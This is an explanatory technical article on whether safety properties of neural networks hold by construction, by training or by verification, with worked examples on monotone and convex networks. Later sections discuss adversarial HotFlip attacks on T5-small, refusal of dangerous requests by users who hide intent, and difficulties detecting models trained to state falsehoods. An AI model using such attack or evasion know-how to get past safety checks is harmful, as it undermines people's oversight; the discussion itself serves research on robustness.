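# Guaranteed by architecture or learned in training: securing safety-relevant properties of AI models

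## What it means for a property to hold by construction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by training on examples. A property of the network holds by construction if the function's structure guarantees it for all values of the weights. A learned property depends on the particular values that training produced. The distinction matters to people who rely on a network in a car or a power grid, partly because testing can miss rare failures and developers keep changing the weights after testing.

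### Networks, training and fine-tuning

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a set of numbers called biases, and passes the results through a fixed function, the activation. A common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the whole network is a composition of the layers' functions.

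*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two small networks that have the same layout, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output, but different parameters. The first, with weights of 1, 0 and −1, returns exactly the larger of its two inputs for every pair. The second, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, comes close on some pairs, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). If tested only on those three pairs, it would seem to be a decent maximum function. But for (−5, −3), all three units output zero and the network returns 0.07 instead of −3. A subtler fault is that, with the second input at 9, raising the first from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 9.026 to 9.021, whereas a maximum never falls when an input rises.

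Training is the search for good weights. The algorithm computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are on some examples, and a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the large models behind chatbots are first pre-trained on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on new data or rewards. Developers use it to fit a model to a purpose before release, and often to update it afterwards.

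Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many people train an adapter instead. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) writes as

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where the rank r is a small number and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights; at rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and after training the user can add the correction into W₀ and keep a single matrix. The word "frozen" can mislead here. W₀ stays put, but the network computes with W, and W has moved.

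### Typical inputs and the worst input

Most measurements of a network are averages over a sample of inputs. A claim that something never happens must hold even for the worst input, so a sample can refute it but cannot prove it.

The scale of deployment makes rare failures in language models hard to rule out by testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million draws out a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a service handling a billion queries a day will produce roughly a thousand daily. To forecast such risks, Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour and project how the largest of those probabilities grows with the number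 of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful, but it assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries and that attackers do not adapt.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Random changes rarely produce them, but a computer can find them with little computation. So a network can do very well on ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker adapts and searches for these inputs.

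In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict safe, low-cost settings for electricity grids of up to 793 nodes. On 5,000 held-out demand scenarios, most violations of the grid's limits were minor. The team then ran a verifier, a program that bounds the violation over the whole continuous range of inputs, and the bounds were larger than the worst violations in the test set. Part of that gap may be overestimation, because a verifier that runs out of time reports a safe overestimate. But a grid operator can't distinguish overestimation from real danger by drawing more samples.

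Statistical guarantees hold with a stated probability, which makes them stronger than evidence from a sample but weaker than a proof. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls them more feasible for complex systems but warns that they may miss rare events.

### Four ways of holding a property

Guaranteeing a property requires a specification that states precisely what the network must do, and for which inputs and conditions. Let P(θ, x) mean that a network with parameters θ meets the specification at input x, where x is a pair of inputs if the specification compares two. The statement "the network has this property" can mean any of four claims, which differ in what follows the words "for all".

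| Way of holding the property | The claim | Weights covered | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By construction | for all θ and all x, P(θ, x) | every value the parameters can take | every permitted input |
| Kept by the training algorithm | for all θ in a set C and all x, P(θ, x), and training never leaves C | every value in C | every permitted input |
| Verified after training | for all x in a region R, P(θ*, x) | the one trained setting θ* | every input in R |
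| Learned | P(θ*, x₁), …, P(θ*, xₙ) | the one trained setting θ* | the n inputs someone tried |

A very small model can illustrate all four. It predicts a car's stopping distance in metres from its speed x in km/h, using the formula f(x) = wx + b. The specification is that the prediction must never fall as speed rises. Since f(x′) − f(x) = w(x′ − x), this holds for every pair of speeds exactly when w is not negative. Suppose the fast cars in the training data happen to have much better brakes, which skews the data so that the best-fitting slope is −0.2. Near that point the loss looks like (w + 0.2)², so training pulls w below zero unless something prevents it.

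**By construction.** The designer does not train w at all. The trainable number is v, and the model computes w from it by the softplus function:

w = softplus(v) = ln(1 + eᵛ).

Since eᵛ is positive for every v, 1 + eᵛ is greater than 1, so its logarithm, w, is positive. The weight w is about 2.13 at v = 2, 0.69 at v = 0, and 0.0067 at v = −5. The skewed data keep pushing v down throughout training, and w approaches zero but stays positive. A rule like this is called a parametrization. It converts raw parameters (here v), which training can move anywhere, into the effective weights (here w) that the network uses. The proof that w is positive doesn't depend on the data, the loss or the optimizer, so it holds whatever they are.

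Even in an example this small, the construction can slow training. The slope of softplus shrinks as v falls, and at v = −5 a change in v moves w by less than 1% as much, so a weight that has drifted there is slow to come back. Software also doesn't always follow the formula exactly. The manual entry *Softplus* for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, presents the function as a way to keep an output positive, but above an input of 20 the code simply returns v. The output is still positive, since v is positive there, but this had to be checked.

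**Kept by the training algorithm.** Here w is an ordinary trainable weight, and the algorithm replaces it with max(w, 0) after each step. Suppose w starts at 0.1 and the gradient of the loss is 0.6. A step of half that size takes w to −0.2, and clipping sets it to 0. The next step does the same. The final model has w = 0 and meets the specification, but the formula wx + b also allows w = −0.2, so the protection comes from the training program. *Layer weight constraints*, a page in the Keras manual, describes projections applied after each gradient update "when using fit()", the library's own training routine. A team that writes its own training loop has to add the clipping itself.

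Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, faced this choice in earnest. Their design needs subnetworks in which no weight is negative. They train free weights W and compute with the absolute values |W|, a parametrization that does the same job as softplus. In a preliminary experiment they tried clipping instead. After 120 passes through the data, 32.3% of the weights were exactly zero, and R², the share of the variation in the target that the model accounts for, had dropped from 0.98 to 0.76. It would be unwise to conclude that clipping is always this bad. They clipped once every 30 passes, which lets weights wander far below zero before being cut off, and they tried it on a single one-dimensional curve. (It also means that for most of the run the network was outside the permitted set.)

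Harder constraints can be enforced with gentler corrections. Brau and colleagues describe optimizers that move a weight matrix along the curved surface of permitted matrices, whereas an ordinary straight step would take the matrix off that surface.

When the property is **verified after training**, the engineer trains w freely and then checks its value. With the skewed data, w is −0.2, so the check fails and the engineer has to do more work on the model. With better data, w might be 0.4, and then a single comparison proves the property for all speeds. The proof covers only the value 0.4, so it lapses at the next update, even if the new value would also pass.

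In a real network, nobody can read the property off one weight. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how the verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an input in the region R at which the specification fails. Ruling out every such input proves the property. The search can take a great deal of computation, and the size of R varies enormously between results. Giraud and colleagues cover the entire input range of a grid model, while the robustness checks for driver-monitoring networks that Grese and Pasareanu explain in *Verification of the learned model* cover only small regions around individual data points. Calling a network "verified" without stating R therefore tells readers very little.

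**Learned.** Last, the engineer may only discourage negative values, by adding a penalty λw² to the loss whenever w is below zero. Setting the gradient of (w + 0.2)² + λw² to zero gives

w = −0.2 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 9 the weight settles at −0.02, and with λ = 99 at −0.002. No finite λ brings it to zero. At λ = 99, the prediction falls by two centimetres between 50 and 60 km/h, so a tester who rounds to the nearest metre will probably see nothing wrong. The model has a learned tendency, which means it shows the property on the inputs tested but nothing in its structure enforces it. In this toy model anyone can find the fault by reading w, but a network with millions of weights has no single number to check for it, so the results on tested inputs are the only evidence.

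Giraud and colleagues train their grid networks with penalties of this form, squared violations of each limit, and say that this gives no formal guarantee. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that fixed penalties are usually the wrong tool for a non-negotiable requirement. They criticize a slightly different formula, which adds the constrained quantity itself, times a fixed coefficient, to the loss, and they exempt classical methods that penalize only violations. They give an example in which no coefficient produces the right answer. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit less than 1. With a coefficient under 1, the formula selects π/2, where sin x equals 1 and violates the limit. With a coefficient over 1, it selects 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. The right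 answer lies between these two points.

Their other complaint also applies to the toy model. Lowering λ relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. A language model that must produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having documented the trade-off.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Softplus keeps the slope of the stopping-distance model above zero but doesn't ensure that the slope is correct. On the skewed data, the model predicts nearly the same distance at every speed, so it is useless even though its slope is still positive.

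Research models have the same gap. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, built a layer that computes how a fixed pool of a resource divides among competing consumers. They proved that adding a competitor never raises the amount left free, however strongly each consumer holds the resource, and that this stays true at every step of training. When applied to gene silencing by small RNA molecules, the layer predicted the direction of the effect correctly in two laboratory studies but was less accurate about its size. At the top of one range, it predicted 0.71, while the measured value was 0.5. Brau and colleagues make the corresponding point that a classifier with guaranteed stability, if confidently wrong about one input, stays confidently wrong for every nearby input.

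A guarantee can also be sound without covering what matters most. Whoever asked for a stopping-distance model probably cared most that it should never predict too short a distance. The specification instead requires that the predicted distance never fall as speed rises, because that is easy to write down. The difficulty is general. As Bollig notes, nobody can state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would hardly need a network to recognise one. Designers therefore guarantee what they can formalize, such as stability under small changes, and must judge without a proof whether that covers the danger they had in mind.

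Finally, "for all θ" covers only the raw parameters of one particular program, not other programs that might replace it. Brau and colleagues point out that after training one can compute the effective weights once and store them, which makes the network as fast to run as an unconstrained one. The stored file may then contain w but not v or the softplus. The network behaves identically until someone fine-tunes it, which updates w directly as an ordinary weight and can make it negative.

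## Deciding whether a requirement can be built in

A designer can often work out before training whether a network can have a required property by construction. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Can the designer state the requirement in terms of inputs and outputs they can name?
2. If every layer has the property, does the whole network have it? If not, can a single step impose it?
3. Do the networks that obey the requirement still include good ones?
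4. What does the requirement assume about the world?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give a reason to decide early whether a requirement can be built in. By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour meets a given non-trivial requirement. A designer can avoid this problem by starting from parts with a proved property and joining them only in ways that preserve it. The theorem does not rule out checking an ordinary network with a fixed-size input, because the network always finishes and someone could in principle test every input. In practice there are too many inputs to test, since even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ cases.

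### Stating the requirement

The table writes five requirements as conditions on a model f with input x.

| Requirement | Condition | What the designer must define |
|---|---|---|
| A higher income never lowers the score | f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for all x, z and δ > 0 | the income input z |
| The controller never commands more than 5 N | −5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 5 for all x | the output and its unit |
| The same molecule rotated gets the same energy | f(Rx) = f(x) for all x and every rotation R | the atoms' coordinates |
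| The assistant refuses dangerous requests | f(x) is a refusal for all x in D | D, the set of dangerous requests |
| The assistant is honest | f(x) asserts nothing the model believes to be false | the model's beliefs |

The conditions for income, force and energy are fully defined, and a programmer could test any single case against them. The two conditions for the assistant look similar but depend on concepts that nobody has defined.

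A model can fail to learn a requirement that is easy to state, such as that better grades should never lower a candidate's predicted chance of passing an exam. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a small network on 19,064 examples to predict who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Among candidates with an LSAT score of 15, the network gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. They also trained a simpler model whose prediction could never fall when either input rose. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, against 94.89% for the network, so the constraint did not measurably reduce accuracy here.

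### From layers to the whole network

A property is closed under composition if, whenever two functions have it, feeding the output of one into the other gives a function that also has it. Monotonicity is closed under composition because if f and g never decrease, then x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), which implies g(f(x)) ≤ g(f(x′)). The same argument works for lists of numbers if ≤ means that no entry in the first list is larger than the matching entry in the second. So a designer can make a network of any depth monotone by making every layer monotone.

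Composing two convex functions does not always produce a convex function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Both x² − 1 and y² are convex, but putting the first into the second gives (x² − 1)², which is 0 at −1, 1 at 0, and 0 again at 1. The straight line between the points at −1 and 1 therefore runs below the graph at 0, so the composition is not convex. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) note in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that composition preserves convexity when the functions are also monotone.

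The force limit needs no help from the layers. If the network produces any number v, a last step can output

u = max(−5, min(5, v)),

which lies between −5 and 5 whatever v is. For the molecule, the designer can act at the beginning instead, replacing the atoms' coordinates with the distances between them. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so all later layers receive the same numbers and return the same energy.

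### Whether good functions remain

A network that always outputs zero satisfies the force limit, the income rule and the rotation rule, so the restriction must also allow networks that perform the task better.

The universal approximation theorem is the standard reassurance about unrestricted networks. For any continuous function t on a bounded set of inputs and any tolerance ε > 0, some network f satisfies |f(x) − t(x)| ≤ ε at every input in the set. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the network may have to be enormous. A network can also closely approximate a function that obeys a rule and still break the rule, as Min and Azizan (2024) stress in *HardNet*. If the limit is 5 N and the ideal controller sometimes commands exactly that, a network within 0.01 N of it may command 5.01 N. According to *CAffNet* (2026), the same problem exists for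 transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

A restricted family needs an approximation theorem of its own, and the obvious construction can fail to have one. The simplest way to make a ReLU network monotone is to forbid negative weights, but every such network is also convex. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, show what this rules out with the square root, which is monotone but bends the wrong way. Suppose a convex N stays within c of √x between 0 and 1. Then N(0) ≤ c and N(1) ≤ 1 + c, and since N can't rise above the line joining its endpoints,

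N(¼) ≤ ¼ + c.

But √¼ is ½, so N(¼) must also be at least ½ − c. Both bounds can hold only if c ≥ ⅛, so extra width, depth or data can't reduce the error below ⅛.

A different construction can solve the problem without dropping the requirement. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers suffice to approximate any continuous monotone function if each unit switches abruptly from 0 to 1, and Sartor and colleagues obtain a similar result for ReLU with a different sign constraint. The network may have to be larger, however. Mikulincer and Reichman also construct a monotone function of d inputs that an ordinary network of such switching units can approximate with a number of units polynomial in d, whereas a network with only non-negative weights needs exponentially many. Their function is a worst case taken from the theory of logic circuits, so it doesn't show that monotone networks for predicting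 credit scores or house prices must be that large.

Clipping to 5 N doesn't make the network less accurate when the ideal command t is between −5 and 5, because moving v to the nearest permitted value can't take it further from t. Min and Azizan prove a more general version for several linear limits that vary with the input, provided the limits never contradict each other. They also tested built-in limits on a one-dimensional curve that had to avoid certain regions, using 50 training points from the middle of the range. A plain network had a mean squared error of 1.85 and broke the limits by up to 3.16. Penalizing violations at the training points made both figures slightly worse. With the limits built in, the error was 0.16 and there were no violations, presumably because the limits supplied information where there was no training data.

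### What the world has to be like

Rotating a molecule on its own doesn't change its energy. In an electric field, however, the energy can depend on which way the molecule points, and a network with built-in rotation invariance will then be wrong for some orientations, however much data it is trained on.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the minimum error rate that such a mistake causes. A digit classifier that ignores half-turns must give the same label to a 6 and the 9 it becomes when rotated. Even if it chooses the more common label for each such pair, its error rate is at least the total share of images with the less common label. If sixes and nines each make up a tenth of the images and each has its rotated partner in the data, at least a tenth of all answers are wrong.

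In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues against hard constraints partly because of this danger. He recommends a flexible network with a soft preference for the expected structure. In earlier experiments that he cites, such a preference worked as well as an exact rotation constraint on molecules, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate. This is good advice when the goal is accuracy, but a soft preference is a learned tendency. Wilson's argument concerns how well models predict new data and does not address how they behave on the worst input.

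The income rule assumes less about the world, but people can easily read too much into it. It compares two applicants who are identical in every other input. An applicant who takes a better-paid job may also have less time with their current employer, and their score can fall for that reason. Wang and Gupta also show that a score can rise with an input for every individual profile and still be lower on average in the group where that input is higher, if the groups differ in other ways.

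The proof for the controller covers only the force it commands. Someone has to check that the motor delivers that force and that 5 N is harmless, because the same force that gives a nudge through a rubber gripper could injure someone through a needle.

### Refusing dangerous requests and being honest

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To build refusal into the architecture, a designer would have to define which token sequences are dangerous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of length 100, too many to list, and no known formula separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

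The prompt's tokens may not contain enough information to tell whether the user has a harmful purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 two prompts that asked for exactly the same technical information. The model answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording suggested a harmful purpose. A user with such a purpose can leave the hint out. A flat refusal is also often the wrong response. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether a model adjusts how much help it gives when the purpose varies from benign to malicious and the task stays roughly the same.

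OpenAI's newer training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, is based on judging the reply instead of the request. Under its policy on wrongdoing, the criterion is whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". That may well be a better criterion, but a trained model has to judge whether a reply meets it, so the requirement is no closer to being a formula.

Even a much narrower requirement is hard to guarantee when it depends on meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must recognise whenever someone asks if it is human, a question people can phrase in endless ways. A verifier can prove that a network treats a whole region of sentence vectors (lists of numbers that each represent a sentence) as this question. But usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such a region correspond to real sentences, and some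 of those may mean something else. They give the example "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which a language model produced as a paraphrase of the question about being human.

Melo and colleagues suggest a last step that would work for any requirement. A judge function checks each output, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge accepts. The proof is immediate, but it shows only that every released output passes the judge. If the judge is a list of banned words, the system is guaranteed not to print those words. If it is a trained classifier, the system can still release harmful replies that the classifier misses. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

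Honesty is harder still to specify. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines honesty as whether a model's statement matches its own belief, and accuracy as whether that belief matches the facts. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is therefore honest but inaccurate. A designer can identify the statement, but the belief is neither an input nor an output. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tries to detect statements a model believes to be false, acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. Earlier work mostly relied on common sense or on the model's answers in related contexts. Those answers can mislead because developers can train a model to output false statements that have little to do with its beliefs, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. A designer could still guarantee something narrower, such as that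 every figure in a reply appears in a given database, which would be useful but would not show that the model believes what it says.

### A language model with monotone layers

When a concept lacks a definition, a designer can look for it inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to read a concept from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can score how strongly a prompt restricts the answer, the designer can try to constrain the network in terms of that score. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues propose a construction of this kind in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026). They start from the expectation that adding a safety instruction should never make a response more permissive. For example, a request to explain a process safely, without actionable steps, should get an answer at least as restricted as a plain request to explain it.

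Cooper and colleagues use T5-small, a transformer with about 60 million parameters. Its attention sublayers move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward sublayers then process each position separately. The researchers replace only the feed-forward sublayers, which hold about 24 million of the parameters.

Let h be the list of 512 numbers at one position, and let A be a fixed matrix whose rows are probes, so that Ah is a list of concept scores. (Directions taken from other classifiers can serve as the rows too.) The new sublayer computes

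F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where A⁺ is a fixed matrix with AA⁺ = I, and g is a small network whose weights softplus keeps positive. Multiplying by A gives AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah). Now take a second state h′ with Ah ≤ Ah′. Since g is monotone, g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′), and therefore AF(h) ≤ AF(h′). The sublayer preserves the order of the scores for every value of its trainable parameters, so this is a genuine property by construction.

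The result is also far from the original aim. The proof starts with two internal states that are already in the right order, and nothing guarantees that adding a safety instruction produces that order. The probes learned what counts as "more restricted" from examples. Unconstrained attention is a bigger gap. An added instruction consists of extra tokens, which can affect the processing at other positions only through attention. If attention turns scores of 1 and 2 into −1 and −2, the next feed-forward sublayer will preserve the reversed order. Cooper and colleagues leave attention unconstrained on purpose, because a word like "not" has to be able to reverse a meaning. They state that their definition "does not assert global monotonicity of the full Transformer".

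Cooper and colleagues had T5-small summarize 100 news articles while an attack called HotFlip replaced up to five tokens in each, using gradients to choose the most harmful replacements. The attack succeeded on 69% of articles against the original T5-small and on 19% against the monotone version. A fairer baseline is a T5-small with the same fine-tuning but no constraint, against which the attack succeeded on 63%. The monotone version's ordinary summaries were slightly worse, scoring 24.2 rather than 25.0 on a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary. Success meant damaging a summary, which the paper defines in one place as a drop of more than 10% in that score and in another as a rise of more than 10% in the loss. None of the tests included a safety instruction or a dangerous request.

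The large fall from 63% to 19% suggests that a structural constraint can improve behaviour it doesn't guarantee. But the improvement is a learned tendency of one trained model, measured on 100 articles. Repeating the attack with two other random seeds gave identical results, probably because the attack involves little randomness, but this doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. The comparison model also apparently kept T5's original feed-forward sublayers, so part of the gain could come from replacing them rather than from monotonicity. Testing a version with the new sublayers and unrestricted weights would help to separate the two effects.

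Cooper and colleagues' own explanation is another reason for caution. They argue that units in the monotone sublayers saturate, meaning their output stops responding to changes in input, which shrinks the gradients that HotFlip relies on. If so, the harmful replacements may still exist but be harder for HotFlip to find. Their only other attack searched for short strings that would disrupt every article, and it raised the loss by less than 1% on all three models, too little to show a difference between them. They did not try an attack that tests replacements on individual articles without using gradients.

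## Making outputs monotone or convex in chosen inputs

Monotone layers gave a language model only an indirect guarantee, because nobody can define exactly when one text is "more" than another. Incomes, debts, engine weights and waiting times can be ordered, so a designer can make a model that uses them monotone from input to output. Several constructions do this, and the newer ones repair a flaw in the oldest.

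### Non-negative weights

Archer and Wang proposed the oldest construction in 1993, according to *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019). Each layer computes

zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ),

where z₀ is the input x, no entry of Wₖ is negative, and the activation σ never decreases. The proof is by induction over the layers. Take two inputs with x ≤ x′ in every entry, and suppose the order has survived up to layer k, so that zₖ ≤ zₖ′. Then

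(Wₖzₖ′ + bₖ) − (Wₖzₖ + bₖ) = Wₖ(zₖ′ − zₖ) ≥ 0,

since every term on the right is a product of non-negative numbers. Applying σ keeps the order, so zₖ₊₁ ≤ zₖ₊₁′, and the same step repeats until the output. The biases cancel, so training can set them freely.

With ReLU as the activation, these are the convex networks that couldn't fit the square root. They are convex because non-negative sums of convex functions are convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function. A risk that rises and then levels off, with values 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2, defeats them in the same way. If a network N comes within e of all three values, then N(0) ≤ e, N(2) ≤ 1 + e and N(1) ≥ 1 − e. Convexity keeps N(1) at or below the average of N(0) and N(2), so

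1 − e ≤ ½(e + 1 + e) = ½ + e,

which gives e ≥ 0.25. The straight line 0.25 + 0.5x already achieves that error, so on these points a network with a million units can do no better than a line.

The usual remedy was long a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Sartor and colleagues list its drawbacks. A network of sigmoids has a bounded output, so it can't follow a trend beyond the training data. Sigmoids are also nearly flat for inputs far from 0, which shrinks the gradients. Non-negative weights make this worse because positive contributions add up to large inputs instead of cancelling.

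### Repairs for the convexity problem

A single unit that bends the other way fits the three points exactly. Reflecting ReLU through the origin gives −ReLU(−u), which equals min(u, 0). This function also never decreases, but it is concave, and

N(x) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0)

takes the values 0, 1 and 1. Runje and Shankaranarayana built a design on this idea in 2023. In each layer some units use a convex activation, some use its concave reflection, and some use a bounded activation derived from the two.

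Their design also handles partial monotonicity, where the output must be monotone in only some inputs. As De Lara (2025) restates it in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, the designer gives each input a sign: 1 if the output must rise with it, −1 if the output must fall, and 0 if the input is unconstrained. The first layer replaces each weight w with |w| for inputs with sign 1 and −|w| for inputs with sign −1, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Later layers use |w| throughout, which preserves the directions set in the first layer. Hernández, Win and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Particle Dynamics*, use the signs (1, −1) for an energy that must rise with entropy and fall with volume.

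Sartor and colleagues showed that the bounded activation is unnecessary. ReLU is flat on the left and its reflection is flat on the right, so alternating them from layer to layer can produce a step. For example,

ReLU(min(10x − 0.5, 0) + 1)

is 0 up to x = −0.05 and 1 from x = 0.05 onwards, and larger weights make the step sharper. Their four-layer proof combines such steps into a staircase that can follow any monotone function.

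They get the same effect from plain ReLU by forbidding positive weights instead of negative ones. The function N above can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a ReLU network whose two weights are both −1. The two minus signs cancel, so the output never decreases as x increases, but the function is concave, whereas a single ReLU with positive weights is convex. The signs cancel in the same way for any even number of layers. Such a network can be hard to train, because if the biases start at zero and the inputs are positive, the first layer outputs only zeros and passes back no gradient.

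Their final design avoids this by letting each weight's sign choose the activation:

z = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls, and a negative weight turns that fall into a rise. Every weight matrix is therefore permitted, and the usual random starting values work.

Other constructions don't rely on the signs of weights at all. A **lattice** is a lookup table with interpolation. With two inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it stores a value for each corner of a square, and its slope in the first input is

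(1 − y)(f₁₀ − f₀₀) + y(f₁₁ − f₀₁),

where y is the second input. Two comparisons between neighbouring corners (f₁₀ ≥ f₀₀ and f₁₁ ≥ f₀₁) are enough to guarantee monotonicity. But a lattice with D inputs needs 2ᴰ corner values, which is 8,192 for 13 inputs and about 268 million for 28. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices.

A designer can also **integrate a positive function**, as in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019). A network g with free weights and positive outputs gives

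f(x) = f(0) + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt,

which can only rise. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, cautions that with several inputs the guarantee holds only up to the error of the numerical integration. A deliberately crude case shows how this can happen. Suppose the program estimates the integral from one sample at the midpoint, as x·g(x/2), and g(0.5) = 2 while g(0.6) = 1. The estimate is 2 at x = 1 but 1.2 at x = 1.2. Real programs take many samples, which makes such reversals smaller without ruling them out.

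Finally, a **Lipschitz network plus a linear term** uses a network g whose output changes by at most λδ when the input changes by δ. The sum g(x) + λx never decreases as x increases, because when x rises by δ, the linear term rises by λδ and g falls by at most λδ. The sum's slope is at most 2λ, so the model can't fit a steep rise if λ is too small.

### Convex outputs and reliable minimization

Convexity is valuable when another program has to minimize the network's output, for example to choose the best control action, although it was a flaw when the aim was a general monotone function. An ordinary network can have many local minima, and a search may stop at one that isn't the lowest overall. In a convex function, every local minimum is also a global minimum.

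Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, build such functions from layers of the form

zₖ₊₁ = g(Uₖzₖ + Vₖy + bₖ),

where y is the input. The first layer has no z term, and the activation g is convex and never decreases. The entries of Uₖ must be non-negative, because zₖ is a convex function of y and multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave. The matrices Vₖ can contain any numbers, since Vₖy is linear in y and adding a linear function to a convex one leaves it convex. For instance,

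ReLU(y − 1) + ReLU(1 − y) = |y − 1|

uses a weight of −1 on the input but only positive weights on the hidden units.

The Vₖ terms are skip connections, which carry the input y directly to later layers. An ordinary network can pass y through hidden units, since y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), but the subtraction needs a negative weight, which the rule for Uₖ forbids. Without skip connections, the later layers would lose access to y itself.

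A search on a convex function can also tell how close it is to the minimum. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so the tangents at the points already visited give a lower bound. For |y − 1|, the tangents at 0 and 3 are 1 − y and y − 1. They cross at y = 1, at height 0. No value of the function can be lower than 0, and since the function equals 0 there, the search is finished. Amos and colleagues use a refined version of this method and typically stop after five iterations. (Training the network remains an ordinary non-convex problem. The convexity is in y, not in the weights.)

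Few tasks require convexity in every input. Amos and colleagues also give a partially convex version, which is convex in an action y but can depend on the situation x in any way.

*Fast and Reliable $N-k$ Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) uses a convex network to decide quickly whether a power grid would stay within its limits if k components failed. The network labels an operating point safe when its output is at most zero, and because the network is convex, these points form a convex set. This makes it tractable to check whether the set lies inside the truly safe region, which would require a much harder search with an ordinary network. If the set extends outside that region, the method rescales the network until it no longer does.

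The sign rule is stricter when a network feeds its own output back in to predict several steps ahead. The skip weights must then be non-negative too, according to *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023). This makes the network monotone as well as convex, so it stays convex when composed with itself.

Implementations also differ in how they enforce convexity. The code for *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) raises every restricted weight to at least 10⁻⁸ after each update, so the training algorithm keeps the network convex. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, models soft tissue with an energy function that needs to be convex, because convexity is closely related to mechanical stability. He trains a monotone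 network with squared weights to represent the energy's derivative. Integrating an increasing derivative always gives a convex function. On one synthetic curve, the monotone network fitted the derivative better than an input convex network with the same number of parameters and ran about twice as fast.

Convexity is dangerous when two good actions have a bad one between them. A car can pass an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (+1), but steering straight ahead (0) causes a crash. Any convex cost f satisfies

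f(0) ≤ ½f(−1) + ½f(1),

so a model that correctly gives both swerves a low cost must give the crash a low cost as well. No amount of training data can correct this.

### Penalties, verification and repair

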